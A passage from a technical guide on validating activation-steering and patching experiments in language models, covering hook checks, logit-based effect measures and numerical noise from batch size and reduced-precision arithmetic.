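| Entering layer 17 | 0 | αv | 0 |
| Entering layers 18 to 31 and the final normalisation | 0 | Normally not 0 | Normally not 0 |

The zeros are certain, apart from numerical noise between runs, but the non-zero entries are only expected. A later position may attend to position 20 so weakly that the change rounds away. Some models use sliding-window attention in some or all layers, which lets a position attend only to the most recent w positions. An edit then spreads at most w − 1 positions further in each such layer, so more entries on the right of the table must be zero.

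If the edit lands at position 19 instead of 20, position 19 changes where the table requires a zero. If it lands at position 21, positions 0 to 19 still show zero difference, but at the input to layer 17, αv appears at position 21 and position 20 is unchanged. Checking only the positions before 20 would miss this error. A common cause of such shifts is the special token that some tokenisers put at the start of a text. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* warns that this behaviour varies between models, even within one architecture.

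Layer numbers are just as easy to confuse. Hugging Face models can return a list called `hidden_states`, whose entry 0 is the embedding, so the output of `layers[16]` is entry 17. The same offset can arise between two studies. *VERS* compares its method with an earlier one called SEAL, and edits the output of block 20 for both. SEAL's original code edits block 19 in the same numbering.

Subtracting the unedited activations from the edited ones does not show whether v came from the wrong layer. If a researcher builds v from entry 16 of `hidden_states` and adds αv to the output of `layers[16]`, the difference there will be exactly αv, even though v was computed from the output of `layers[15]`. Using one function both to collect the activations for v and to choose the edited site prevents this error.

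The derivation assumes that the model is causal, meaning that later tokens cannot change earlier states. A researcher can test this without making any edit. Kirin compared the states from a pass over a whole answer with those from a pass over only its beginning, and the states for the shared tokens matched exactly in all 24 checks.

The pattern also requires the same text in both runs. During generation, steering may change a token, and from then on the two runs process different text, so activations differ even in the layers before the edit. Saving the generated text and replaying it with and without the hook separates the direct effect of an edit from the effect of the different text that follows it. *VERS* did this with 789 steered answers, or 1.93 million tokens, and compared each token's probability in the two runs. For the roughly 1 per cent of tokens directly after an edit, the median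 ratio was 793. For the other tokens, which the edits could affect only through the cached keys and values, the median ratio was 1.00, and 99.1 per cent of ratios were between 0.8 and 1.2.

### Null results that are certain in advance

By the same reasoning, some experiments cannot produce an effect. An earlier position can influence the last one only through attention, so an edit made there after the last attention block cannot reach it. If a researcher edits the output of the last layer at position 20 and reads the logits at position 39, the logit change is zero in every model and at every strength. A liveness check at that site also fails, even though the code is correct.

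This matters for experiments that patch every layer and position in turn and plot the effects as a grid. In the row for the last layer's output, every cell except the one for the final position must be zero. Those zeros would appear whether or not the information had moved to the final position by then, so they aren't evidence that it has.

Confusing which logits predict which token can also guarantee a null result. If a 40-token prompt occupies positions 0 to 39, the logits at position 39 predict the first answer token, which is at position 40. An edit at position 40 can change the predictions for later tokens but not the first answer token's score. A researcher who scores a ready-made answer in one pass can easily choose position 40 by mistake, because the answer starts there.

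Some directions have no effect at any position. GPT-2 and other models with full layer normalisation subtract the mean each time a block reads the stream, and again before the unembedding. Adding the same number to every coordinate therefore doesn't change the input to any block or to the unembedding. In the saved activations, the difference stays αv, up to rounding, from the edited layer to the last, because no layer's output changes. The same vector can affect a model with RMSNorm.

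### Running the hook at strength zero

The zero-strength run tests whether the intervention code changes the stream in any way other than by adding the vector. For example, a hook may convert the stream from bf16 to another number format and back. Going through fp32 loses nothing, but going through fp16 turns any value above 65,504 into infinity. A hook may also rearrange the tensor's dimensions to edit it and then fail to restore them.

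Attaching the hook can also make the program run different code. For example, switching from Flash Attention to eager attention changes the order in which the model adds numbers, which changes the rounding. If the zero-strength run differs slightly from the plain baseline for this reason, the researcher can use the zero-strength run as the baseline. The baseline and the edited run then differ only in the added vector.

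A hook that never runs passes the α = 0 check. So does a hook with the wrong vector, layer, position or sign, because zero times any vector is zero. A line such as `if alpha == 0: return`, which programmers add to save time, makes the check worthless because it skips the code being tested. Some hooks set the component of the stream along v to α instead of using α as a multiplier. With α = 0, these hooks remove that component, so the output should change.

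Kirin used the check before trying to steer Ouro-RLTT towards correct answers. At strength zero, the hooks reproduced ordinary generation exactly. Kirin then confirmed that the effect grew with strength, reached later states and the logits, and lasted about 32 tokens, which rules out a hook that never runs. It then tried seven ways of choosing the direction, including a probe's weights and three trained adapters. None consistently changed the success rate, but the outputs did change, so the code was not the reason steering failed.

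Kirin tested the study's branching code in a similar way. This code copies the model's state partway through a pass, changes the copy and lets it continue. An unchanged copy matched the ordinary run bit for bit during prefill and within bf16 rounding during decoding. A branch without its own cache diverged by a root mean square of about 3.0, so the comparison could detect a real fault.

### Measuring the size of the edit

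The strength α says little about the size of an edit, because that also depends on the length of v and of the stream. The useful number is the ratio

r = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

where h and h′ are the stored vectors at the edited position before and after the edit. Using stored values means that the ratio includes any loss to rounding. If it is well below the intended α‖v‖ / ‖h‖, some of the edit has disappeared. Both lengths should come from the edited position itself. In many models the first token's vector is far longer than the rest, so an average over all positions can make the edit look smaller than it was.

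Published ratios differ widely. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) sets r to about 15 per cent, which requires α = 26 in a 3-billion-parameter model and α = 20 in an 8-billion-parameter one. At the weakest strengths it tested, both of its steering methods performed close to chance. *VERS* scales its vector to the stream, so its α is the intended ratio, and its main setting of 1 adds a vector as long as the stream. To test whether single edits had the effect their meaning implied, it used only 0.25, because at higher strengths even the control edits changed the behaviour. A null result at a ratio of 2 per cent is therefore a very different finding from one at 100 per cent, and α alone is not enough to distinguish them.

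The size can also vary between prompts. In *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), the edit is h + αv with v and the layer fixed, so the difference at the edited site should be αv for every input. *AlphaSteer* (2025) instead multiplies the activation by a learned matrix to compute a new steering vector for each prompt. It aims to make the model refuse malicious requests without affecting harmless ones, and the vectors for harmless prompts are much shorter. A test on only harmless prompts would show almost no effect at a strength that works well on malicious ones. For such methods, the researcher has to save r for each prompt and compare the difference with the vector computed for that prompt.

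Rounding may weaken Kirin's null result on steering. For directions of length one, the strongest setting changed the stream by about 0.0003 in root mean square, while directions calibrated to the stream's scale changed it by up to 0.016. In bf16, a change of 0.0003 is rounded away in any coordinate larger than 0.125, whereas a change of 0.016 survives in coordinates up to 8. The logits changed, so some of the edit got through, but rounding may have removed much of the smaller one. Kirin lists edits that were too small as one possible explanation for the failure.

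### Automatic tests in nnterp and TransformerLens

Some libraries run part of this procedure themselves. When nnterp loads a model, it runs four tests, which Dumas lists:

1. Each module's output has the expected shape.
2. The attention weights at each position sum to one.
3. An intervention changes the model's output.
4. Skipping layers preserves causality.

The shape test can catch errors like the one that followed the transformers 4.54 change, because the tensor for a single prompt has two dimensions, while the tensor for a batch has three. The intervention test checks that the library's access to the model is working.

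A model can load without having passed all four tests. According to nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing*, the attention tests run only if the researcher has requested the attention weights. Setting `allow_dispatch=False`, which avoids loading the model's weights immediately, also skips some tests. nnterp gives a warning if its tests have not covered the installed versions of transformers and NNsight, the library nnterp is built on. The researcher can then run the tests by hand, if necessary on a toy model of the same architecture.

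The documentation also warns that a model may transform the attention weights again after the point where nnterp reads and edits them, so the edited weights may not be the ones the model finally uses. `print_source()` shows where that point is in the code. Dumas adds that the tests may miss subtle errors in identifying modules. The tests also run before the researcher writes an intervention, so they cannot detect a wrong vector or position in it.

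TransformerLens checks its support for a model with a program called `verify_models`. Phase 1 compares the model's outputs with those of the Hugging Face version, and phase 2 tests whether hooks run and whether gradients flow through them. When phase 2 fails, the usual cause, according to TransformerLens, is either that the hook is not registered or that it runs on a tensor that an in-place operation has replaced. In the second case, the hook runs the correct number of times, but its edits may never reach the output.

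These hook tests can pass even when the activations are wrong. The structural test in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.hook_structure module* checks only whether hooks exist, accept registration, run and receive tensors of a compatible shape. Another test, in the *transformer_lens.benchmarks.hook_registration module*, compares the activations with those of a reference model, but its default tolerance of 0.5 is the fraction of mismatches it allows, so it can pass when nearly half of the comparisons fail.

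The function `compare_activation_dicts`, in TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.benchmarks.utils` module, lists the mismatches between two sets of saved activations. Its default tolerance is an absolute difference of 0.00001. This suits the differences that must be zero and the zero-strength run in fp32, but at the edited site the researcher must subtract αv before comparing. The debugging guide recommends starting with a one-token text, because most errors in adding a new model appear there. Testing an intervention also requires a longer text, because an edit at the wrong position can't be detected with only one token.

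## Measuring the change at the logits

An edit can change the activations in later layers without changing the model's output. Comparing the logits of the edited and unedited runs shows whether the output changed, even if the change is far too small to alter the text. Researchers use several measures for this comparison, and for the same pair of runs, one may show a clear effect while another is exactly zero.

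### Two quantities called "logit difference"

The logit change is the edited run's logits minus the unedited run's on the same input, with one value for each token in the vocabulary. It shows whether the edit affected the output at all. The logit gap is the difference between the logits of two answers, such as A and B, within one run. Comparing the gap across the two runs shows whether the edit affected the choice between them. An edit could make the model much more likely to begin with an explanation instead of a letter, which would change many logits but leave the gap between A and B unchanged.

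Papers use "logit difference" for both the gap between the correct and wrong answers' logits and the change in one answer's logit between two runs. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses the term for the gap. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025), "simple logit difference" appears to mean the change in the correct answer's logit. The paper warns that this measure overlooks components that help the correct answer by lowering the wrong answers' logits, so it measures the change relative to the average change over all four options. The warning doesn't apply to the gap, which grows when the wrong answer's logit falls, but a reader who took "logit difference" to mean the gap would think it did.

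### One edit, five measures

Suppose the model from the running example gets a second question, on which it is more certain. Without the edit, the logits are 12.0 for A and 8.0 for B. With the edit, they are 11.5 and 9.5. The gap falls from 4 to 2. If A and B hold nearly all the probability, A's share depends only on the gap:

p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

The probability of A falls from 0.982 to 0.881, so the odds in favour of A drop from about 55 to 1 to about 7 to 1. The greedy answer is A in both runs.

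| Measure | Value here | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute logit change | 1.5 | A change in any token's logit | Whether the change matters to the task, or even to the probabilities |
| KL divergence | 0.073 | Changes in the probabilities of likely tokens | The direction of the change, and most changes to unlikely tokens |
| Shift in logit gap | −2.0 | Movement between the two answers, even far from a tie | Changes that raise or lower both answers equally |
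| Normalised patching score | 0.25 | How much of a known difference the edit reproduces | The absolute size of the effect |
| Rate of changed top tokens | 0 | Changes to the greedy output | Any change that stops short of the threshold |

The largest absolute logit change is the maximum of |z′ − z| over the vocabulary, where z and z′ are the logits without and with the edit. The value of 1.5 is correct only if no other token's logit changed more than B's. Because this measure covers every token, it is the best first test of whether the edit had any effect. If it is exactly zero at every position from the edit onwards, the edit had no effect on the stored logits. A large value is much less informative, since it may come from a single token among 100,000 that is unrelated to the question.

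The KL divergence compares two whole probability distributions. With p for the unedited run and p′ for the edited one, it is

KL(p, p′) = sum over all tokens of p · ln(p / p′)

It is zero if the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The order matters. With the unedited run first, the example gives 0.073, and with the edited run first, 0.130, so a paper should state which order it used. Writing δ for the logit change of each token shows how the measure treats small edits:

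KL(p, p′) = ln(sum of p · exp(δ)) − sum of p · δ ≈ ½ · (variance of δ, weighted by p)

The approximation holds when δ is small. Halving a small edit therefore cuts the KL divergence to about a quarter, so the divergence shrinks faster than the logit change. Changes to the logits of unlikely tokens also have little effect on the KL divergence. For example, if an edit raises the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million by 1, the largest absolute logit change is 1 and the KL divergence is about 0.0000007.

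The shift in logit gap is the edited run's gap minus the unedited run's. Its sign shows the direction of the change on a single question, but shifts of opposite sign can cancel in an average. If an edit widens the gap by 2 on half the questions and narrows it by 2 on the other half, the mean shift is zero. The mean absolute shift avoids this cancellation and is 2 in this example.

Logits have no fixed zero point, so how the shift of −2 divides between A and B depends on the reference point. In the raw logits, A fell by 0.5 and B rose by 1.5. If the average logit over the vocabulary also rose by 0.5, then A fell by 1.0 and B rose by 1.0 relative to that average. Log-probabilities avoid this problem because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change them.

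### Which tokens stand for the answers

The logit difference depends on which tokens the researcher compares. A model may give the same answer with or without a capital letter, and each form has its own logit. *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a study of Llama 2, counted every upper- and lower-case variant of the right answer. A researcher who follows only one variant could mistake a shift from "Paris" to "paris" for a loss of knowledge.

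For answers longer than one token, *Beyond Patching* uses only the first token to calculate the logit difference. This fails when both answers begin with the same token, because the difference is then zero whatever the intervention does. Researchers should check for such pairs before running the experiment.

When a question has many acceptable answers, logits can be averaged over sets of words. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studies whether a model expects a living or a non-living thing, so it subtracts the average logit of a set of inanimate words from that of a set of animate ones. The paper first tried two alternatives. One averaged only the highest-scoring words in each set, in case the many irrelevant words diluted the signal. The other used probabilities, which compressed the differences numerically. The paper kept the full average, which was stable across models.

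### What a normalised score of 0.5 means

A shift of −2 may be large for one task and small for another. In activation patching, a natural yardstick is available, because the researcher also has the gap on the prompt that supplied the patched activations. Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, had Llama and Mistral models complete sentences with "able" or "unable" and patched activations between matched sentences. They define the score as

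score = (patched gap − base gap) / (source gap − base gap)

The base gap is the gap on the prompt under test, and the source gap is the gap on the prompt that supplied the activations. A score of 0 means the patch left the gap unchanged, and a score of 1 means it moved the gap to its value on the source prompt. If the source gap in the worked example is −4, the score is (2 − 4) / (−4 − 4) = 0.25.

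Other papers define 100 per cent differently. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) divides the fall in the gap by the original gap, so 100 per cent means that the two answers have become equally likely. On this scale, the same edit scores 50 per cent. In *reward-lens* (2026), a library for models that score answers instead of writing them, 1.0 likewise means that the patch has removed all of the preference for one answer. Because a 0.5 in one paper can describe the same effect as a 0.25 in another, papers need to give the formula along with the number.

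Dividing also inflates the score when the denominator is small. If the source gap were 3.5 instead of −4, the same shift of −2 would give a score of 4. One or two such questions can dominate an average over a dataset. Averaging the shifts and the denominators separately before dividing is safer, as is printing the raw shift next to the score. *Beyond Patching* reports the spread itself, which is the gap on the clean prompt minus the gap on the corrupted one.

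Steering has no source prompt, so it has no such denominator by default. A researcher can make one by changing the prompt to produce the property the steering vector should produce, then measuring how far the gap moves.

### Saturation

The same shift in the gap can change the probability a lot or hardly at all, depending on the gap before the edit. Each edit below lowers the gap by 2.

| Gap | Probability of A | Change in log-probability of A | KL divergence | Greedy answer |
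|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 → 8 | 0.99995 → 0.99966 | −0.0003 | 0.0002 | Still A |
| 4 → 2 | 0.982 → 0.881 | −0.109 | 0.073 | Still A |
| 1 → −1 | 0.731 → 0.269 | −1.000 | 0.462 | B |

In the first row, the probability changes by 0.03 percentage points, which rounds to zero in most tables. A researcher who tested only questions the model answers confidently would conclude that the edit does nothing, although it moved the gap by the same amount in every row.

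Wang and colleagues give a more extreme case. To raise a token's probability from 99 per cent to 99.9999 per cent, its logit has to rise by 9.22 if the other logits stay the same. The probability rises by less than one percentage point, and the log-probability by only 0.01. They therefore measure effects in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The odds of token i against all the others are

p / (1 − p) = exp(zᵢ) / (sum of exp(z) over the other tokens)

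so adding c to zᵢ multiplies the odds by exp(c), and the log-odds rise by exactly c at any starting point. For two answers that hold all the probability between them, the log-odds are the logit gap. With more tokens in play they differ, since the gap compares an answer with one rival and the log-odds compare it with everything else. Some of the paper's figures use logarithms to base 10, in which the same 9.22 becomes 4, so the base is worth checking before comparing effect sizes.

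Log-odds, by contrast, can make a change look important when hardly anyone would notice it in use. If a token's probability rises from 99 to 99.9999 per cent, the token fails to appear once in a million samples instead of once in a hundred. This sensitivity is useful for testing whether an edit has any effect, but a report on whether the effect matters in practice should also include the probabilities.

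### Changes the output cannot register

Adding a constant c to every logit doesn't change the model's probabilities. It also leaves the KL divergence and the logit gap unchanged, but the largest absolute logit change is |c|. To avoid counting such a shift as an effect, the researcher can subtract each run's mean logit before comparing. Heimersheim and Nanda mention that TransformerLens centres the logits by default, so the same edit can produce a different largest change there than in the original model.

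Changing only the length of the final vector has almost no effect either, because of the normalisation. The full formula for RMSNorm, with learned scales g, is

norm(h) = g · h / √(mean(h²) + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying h by a positive number c and cancelling c from top and bottom gives

norm(c·h) = g · h / √(mean(h²) + ε/c²)

Only the term with ε has changed. If mean(h²) is 1 and ε is 0.00001, doubling h raises a logit of 12 by about 0.00005. An edit to the last layer's output that points along the stream therefore barely changes the logits, however large it is, unless it is negative and large enough to reverse the stream.

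The same rescaling in the middle of the network does change the logits. If a hook doubles the output of layer 16, layer 17 still receives almost the same normalised vector and produces almost the same contribution a + f, but it adds this to 2h instead of h. The later layers' contributions are therefore half as large relative to those of the earlier layers, so the final vector points in a different direction.

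Normalisation can also shift the logit gap in a way unrelated to the content of the edit. Bhattacharyya and Wein write the gap as a dot product between the hidden state and one fixed direction, the unembedding vector of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one. Their formula leaves out normalisation, which divides the dot product by the length of the stream. Suppose an edit to the last layer's output is as long as the stream and at right angles both to the stream and to the direction that separates the two answers once the scales g are taken into account. The edit adds nothing to the dot product but makes the stream √2 times as long, so a gap of 4 shrinks to 2.83. In a space of thousands of dimensions, almost any vector of that length comes close to meeting these conditions, so a random one would shrink the gap about as much.

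Rounding can hide a small change in the logits, just as it can erase a small edit to the activations. For this reason, *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) keeps the model's weights in bf16 but computes every difference of logits or log-probabilities in fp32. The multiplication by the unembedding matrix has to produce fp32 values, because converting the logits after the model has rounded them to bf16 doesn't recover the lost precision. A difference that remains after rounding still has to exceed the noise floor to count as an effect.

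### Why patching studies moved from probabilities to logits

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated known experiments and measured the results with probability, normalised logit difference and KL divergence. They found that the choice of metric could change the result.

In one experiment, Zhang and Nanda looked for the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had identified two heads that make the right answer less likely. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by replacing a name, then restored one head at a time to its activation from the original prompt. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean over all heads.

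On the corrupted prompts, the model gave the original answer an average probability of 0.03. A head that works against the answer can't lower this by more than 0.03, and the detection threshold was −0.027. One of the two heads scored −0.022, so the probability metric missed it, while the logit gap and the KL divergence detected both. Replacing all the names reduced the probability to 0.0005, and the probability metric then missed both heads, while the logit gap still detected them. In this experiment, the probability metric would have produced a false null because the probability was too close to zero to fall much further.

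The metrics also gave conflicting results about location. Zhang and Nanda tested where in a prompt GPT-2 XL retrieves a fact about the prompt's subject, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. They corrupted the subject with random noise, then added up the effects of restoring the feed-forward blocks at each token. Measured by probability, the effect at the subject's last token was 1.74 times the effect at its middle tokens. Measured by logit gap, it was only 0.77 times. The experiment alone can't show which order is right, but it shows that a claim about where a model processes a fact can depend on the choice of metric.

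Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the logit gap and advise against measuring probability. They tested models with at most 6 billion parameters and patched only clean activations into corrupted runs. But the argument that a metric needs room to show an effect is arithmetic, so it applies to models of any size.

Heimersheim and Nanda expressed the same preference in 2024, based on their experience with the method. Each component adds a vector to the residual stream, so apart from the normalisation it adds a fixed amount to the gap. For example, a component that lowers the logit of any repeated name by 1 always adds 1 to the gap in favour of the other name. But its effect on the probability depends on the other components' outputs, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. In their example with GPT-2 medium and the Eiffel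 Tower, the log-probability of the right answer stops rising after layer 17, when that answer is already the model's top prediction, but the logit gap can keep growing as the model becomes more confident.

They don't rely on the gap alone. A corrupted prompt usually makes the model confident in the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model can appear to restore the right one. They advise checking the two answers separately and calculating several metrics, which takes little compute compared with running the model.

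Later papers have largely adopted the gap, often alongside a coarser measure. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) asked a model to rate its confidence in an answer from 0 to 9, and blocked attention between chosen positions to find out where the rating comes from. It reports how often the rating's first token changed and how much the gap between the original digit and the average of the other digits changed. Blocking the position just after the answer changed up to about 21 per cent of ratings, but blocking a control position next to it changed about 10 per cent, so the first figure alone would be misleading. Bhattacharyya and Wein define the normalised gap but plot changes in probability for their main patching results. In those plots, late layers appear inactive when a patch doesn't flip the answer, but saturation could hide a moderate shift in the gap.

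### Greedy text as a coarse measure

How far an edit must move the logits to change the greedy token depends on the gap between the two highest logits, which varies from question to question. In the worked example the gap is 4, so an edit that shifts it by −2 doesn't change the answer. The same edit would change the answer to a question with a gap of 1. The rate of changed top tokens therefore depends on both the edit and how many questions in the dataset have a small gap.

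Makelov and colleagues found that the two kinds of measure can differ widely on the same name task in GPT-2 small, where the logit difference between the right and wrong names averages about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. Patching a single direction in one feed-forward layer cut this difference by 46.7 per cent on average but made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2 per cent of cases. They consider this a substantial effect because several components usually contribute to an answer, and three of this strength would robustly flip it, provided their contributions roughly add up.

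Their results also show the reverse. Another direction, in the residual stream, reduced the gap by 111.5 per cent on average, past the 100 per cent at which the two names are equally likely, but the model chose the wrong name in only 45.1 per cent of cases. The average can exceed 100 per cent while most individual cases fall short of it, and a third token may have the highest logit.

A clear shift in the gap also doesn't by itself show that the model ordinarily uses the edited direction. The paper's main claim is that the direction in the feed-forward layer is an illusion. Patching the whole layer didn't reduce the gap at all, while patching the single direction changed the output by activating a pathway that is normally dormant.

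Eftekharizadeh bases a rule about evidence on the contrast between logits and text. The study gives a model a multiple-choice question with a sentence in which an expert endorses a wrong option. It fixes that option as the model's answer, asks for an explanation, and edits the residual stream to test whether the explanation depends on the expert's opinion. It measures the effect of the edit at two endpoints.

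The continuous endpoint uses the distribution over the first token of the explanation. Let p be this distribution without the edit, p\* with the edit, and q the distribution when the prompt names a different wrong option. Let u be the change in each token's log-probability when the prompt names that other option. The score is

Δ = [(p\* − p) · u] / [(q − p) · u]

A score of 1 means the edit moved the distribution as far along this contrast as changing the prompt did. The score is continuous, so it can show a shift of less than 1 per cent. But it uses differences in probability, so tokens with very low probability contribute little to it, as they do to the KL divergence.

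The other endpoint is the written explanation, generated greedily for up to 48 tokens. If the edit never changes which token has the highest logit, the texts generated with and without it are identical and the measured effect is exactly zero. This happened in most cases. In the first of three sets of runs, the effect was zero in 1,126 of 1,164 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 2,975 of 2,988 for Qwen3-8B and 1,987 of 2,010 for Llama-3.2-3B.

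A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed cases, can make such zeros look like precise evidence. If every observed effect is zero, so is every resampled effect, and the confidence interval runs from 0 to 0. Eftekharizadeh attributes this to the coarseness of the measure and bases claims of equivalence only on the continuous endpoint. Even where the control edits did change the text, two different control directions changed it in the same way, so the change gave no information about either direction.

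The study also forbids raising the strength of the edit until the text changes. A single liveness check is enough to show that the code can affect the text. Repeating the experiment at increasing strengths would be a search for a positive result, and a result found that way would provide little evidence about the original edit.

The continuous endpoint covers only one position, so a shift in the first token's probabilities doesn't show that the whole explanation would differ. Eftekharizadeh therefore reports both endpoints and doesn't use a result on one to make up for a failure on the other.

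### Comparing logits on the same text

Like comparing activations, these measures assume that both runs have processed the same tokens. If two generated answers agree on the first eleven tokens and differ on the twelfth, the logits used to choose the twelfth token are the last pair the researcher can compare directly. From the thirteenth token on, the logit change can be very large even if the hook no longer does anything.

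Replaying a fixed text with and without the hook avoids this here too. A single pass gives the logits at every position, so the researcher can compute each of the measures above token by token. The log-probability of the whole text is the sum over its tokens:

ln p(text) = sum over t of ln p(token t | earlier tokens)

Small changes in log-probability add up over a long answer. If an edit lowers the log-probability of each token in a 200-token answer by 0.01, the total falls by 2, and the answer becomes about 7.4 times less likely. Greedy decoding might still produce the same answer word for word.

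Scoring fixed text helps only if the text doesn't depend on the edit. For the written explanations, Eftekharizadeh holds the model's generated text fixed and compares its log-probability under the two versions of the prompt. If the edit leaves the generated text unchanged, the score is unchanged too, and the measured effect is exactly zero. Picking tokens can hide small changes in the probabilities, and scoring the text afterward can't recover them. Passing the unedited run's text through the model with the hook attached avoids this problem, because the edit then acts on the probabilities directly.

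The measured change depends on which text is scored. The unedited model's greedy answer consists of the tokens it ranked first, often with a probability close to 1, where log-probabilities saturate and log-odds are more informative. That answer also omits anything that only the edited model would write, such as a refusal. Generating one text with each model, then scoring both texts with and without the hook, covers what each model would write.

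The hook also has to act on the same positions as during generation. A fixed text goes through the model in one pass, like a prompt, so a hook that runs only during decoding steps never fires, and the logit change is zero at every position. The researcher has to give such a hook the positions of the generated tokens, then check the activations to confirm that the edit appears there.

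## How large a difference must be to exceed numerical noise

In the running example, the edit lowers the logit of A and raises the logit of B by 0.25 each. Two runs without any edit can differ by as much if the model computes in bf16 and the second run uses a different batch size. The researcher therefore has to measure the noise floor before treating a small logit change as an effect.

### Sums that depend on their order

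Computers round after every addition, so the same numbers can give different sums in different orders. In bf16, adding 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 256, because 257 rounds to 256 each time. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. More precise formats also have this problem, but with smaller errors. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) adds eight fp64 numbers whose exact sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different results.

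Each number in the output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of many products, often thousands. With a large batch, each GPU core can compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so many kernels split each sum across cores and add the subtotals at the end. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) explains that software libraries choose different kernels on different GPUs, and that tensor cores, the GPU's circuits for matrix multiplication, round in undocumented ways that vary between generations. When a model runs on several GPUs, each may compute only part of a sum, so the number of GPUs also affects the order of addition.

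These differences begin very small, because most kernels add in fp32 even when the model is in bf16. Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* by inspecting the kernels' machine instructions. They found that most of the error arises when a kernel rounds its result to 16 bits to store it. If the fp32 result lies near the midpoint between two bf16 numbers, a change in its last digit can change which one the kernel stores, so the next kernel receives a number that differs by a whole bf16 step. To test this, they ran a model in fp32 and rounded only the values passed between kernels. Fewer answers changed as they kept more digits.

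### Why a server's answers vary

According to Thinking Machines Lab, random timing is not the main cause of this noise, though many explanations blame it. In these explanations, GPU threads finish in an unpredictable order, and the GPU adds their results as they arrive. The lab quotes an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which attributes the order of addition to thread scheduling.

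The order of a sum depends on thread timing only if the kernel uses atomic additions, which add each result to a shared total as soon as it is ready. The forward pass of a language model normally contains none. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives a result that is identical to the last bit every time. But multiplying one row alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows gives results for that row that differ by up to 1,669, in sums whose individual terms can reach a million. The computation is therefore repeatable at a fixed batch size, but the result for one prompt depends on how many others share the batch. On a server, that number depends on other users' requests, so the variation looks random to any one user.

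Thinking Machines Lab sampled 1,000 answers to one prompt from Qwen3-235B at temperature 0 (greedy decoding) and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

That experiment alone can't separate the two explanations, because the new kernels would also have removed any effect of thread timing. The repeated multiplication is better evidence, and *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) reports a similar check on a whole model. Repeating a batch of eight prompts on Qwen3-4B gave exactly the same scores for all 11 questions tested. Changing the batch size from one to eight changed the answer options' scores by a median of 0.25 and a maximum of 1.75 across 225 questions.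 *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) also describes atomic additions as uncommon in this setting and shows a kernel in which the batch size determines how many parts each sum is split into.

A researcher who has a GPU to themselves should get the same logits every time they run the same batch. Changing the batch size can still change the results, even in PyTorch's deterministic mode. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, kept that mode on throughout and found different activations at different batch sizes.

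### Twelve ways to run the same model

Yuan and colleagues measured how much hardware and batch size can affect results. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on five mathematics and programming benchmarks with greedy decoding. Each model ran in 12 configurations, one for each combination of GPU type (L40S or A100), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). They repeated these runs in bf16, fp16 and fp32.

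The largest variation was on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems. In bf16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 configurations. It was 5.74 points in fp16 and zero in fp32. The small number of problems exaggerates this variation, since each is worth 3.3 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the standard deviation in bf16 was 1.04 points. The text varied far more than the score. On MATH500, over 90 per cent of this model's answers diverged at some point in bf16, compared with 2.2 per cent in fp32.

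In one of their examples, a single step of rounding noise was enough to make two runs produce different answers. At the token where the runs separated, the first gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent, while the second gave them 46.64 and 46.65 per cent. The logit gap between the two words was therefore 0.125 in the first run and almost exactly zero in the second. For a logit between 16 and 32, 0.125 is one bf16 step.

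In an intervention study, changed text is therefore weak evidence of an effect unless the two runs used the same configuration. For shorter outputs, Khatri reports that changing only the batch size in bf16 changed the first generated token for 2.1 per cent of inputs, and by the 20th token the two runs were on different tokens in 25 per cent of cases. A mismatch in batch size could therefore make an edit with no effect appear to change a quarter of the texts by that point. In fp32, the outputs did not diverge at any of the positions checked for any of the 5,610 inputs per model.

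### What it costs to reduce the noise

Several groups have published ways to make runs agree more closely. They differ in what they guarantee, and none covers every source of noise.

| Method | What it changes | What can still differ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | Fix the order of addition for every batch size | Results on different types of GPU | 42 seconds instead of 26 in Thinking Machines Lab's test |
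| LayerCast | Stores weights in bf16 but computes in fp32 | The last digits of fp32 results | 4.2 to 13.1 times as long per token as bf16, by Zhu and colleagues' measurements |
| HEAL | Approximates fp32 on 16-bit hardware | The logits, by small amounts | 1.7 to 2.2 times as long per token as bf16 |
| ReproFuse | Fixes the order of addition in linear layers on every GPU tested | Attention, normalisation and sampling | Less time than LayerCast, by a factor of 1.17 to 3.1 |

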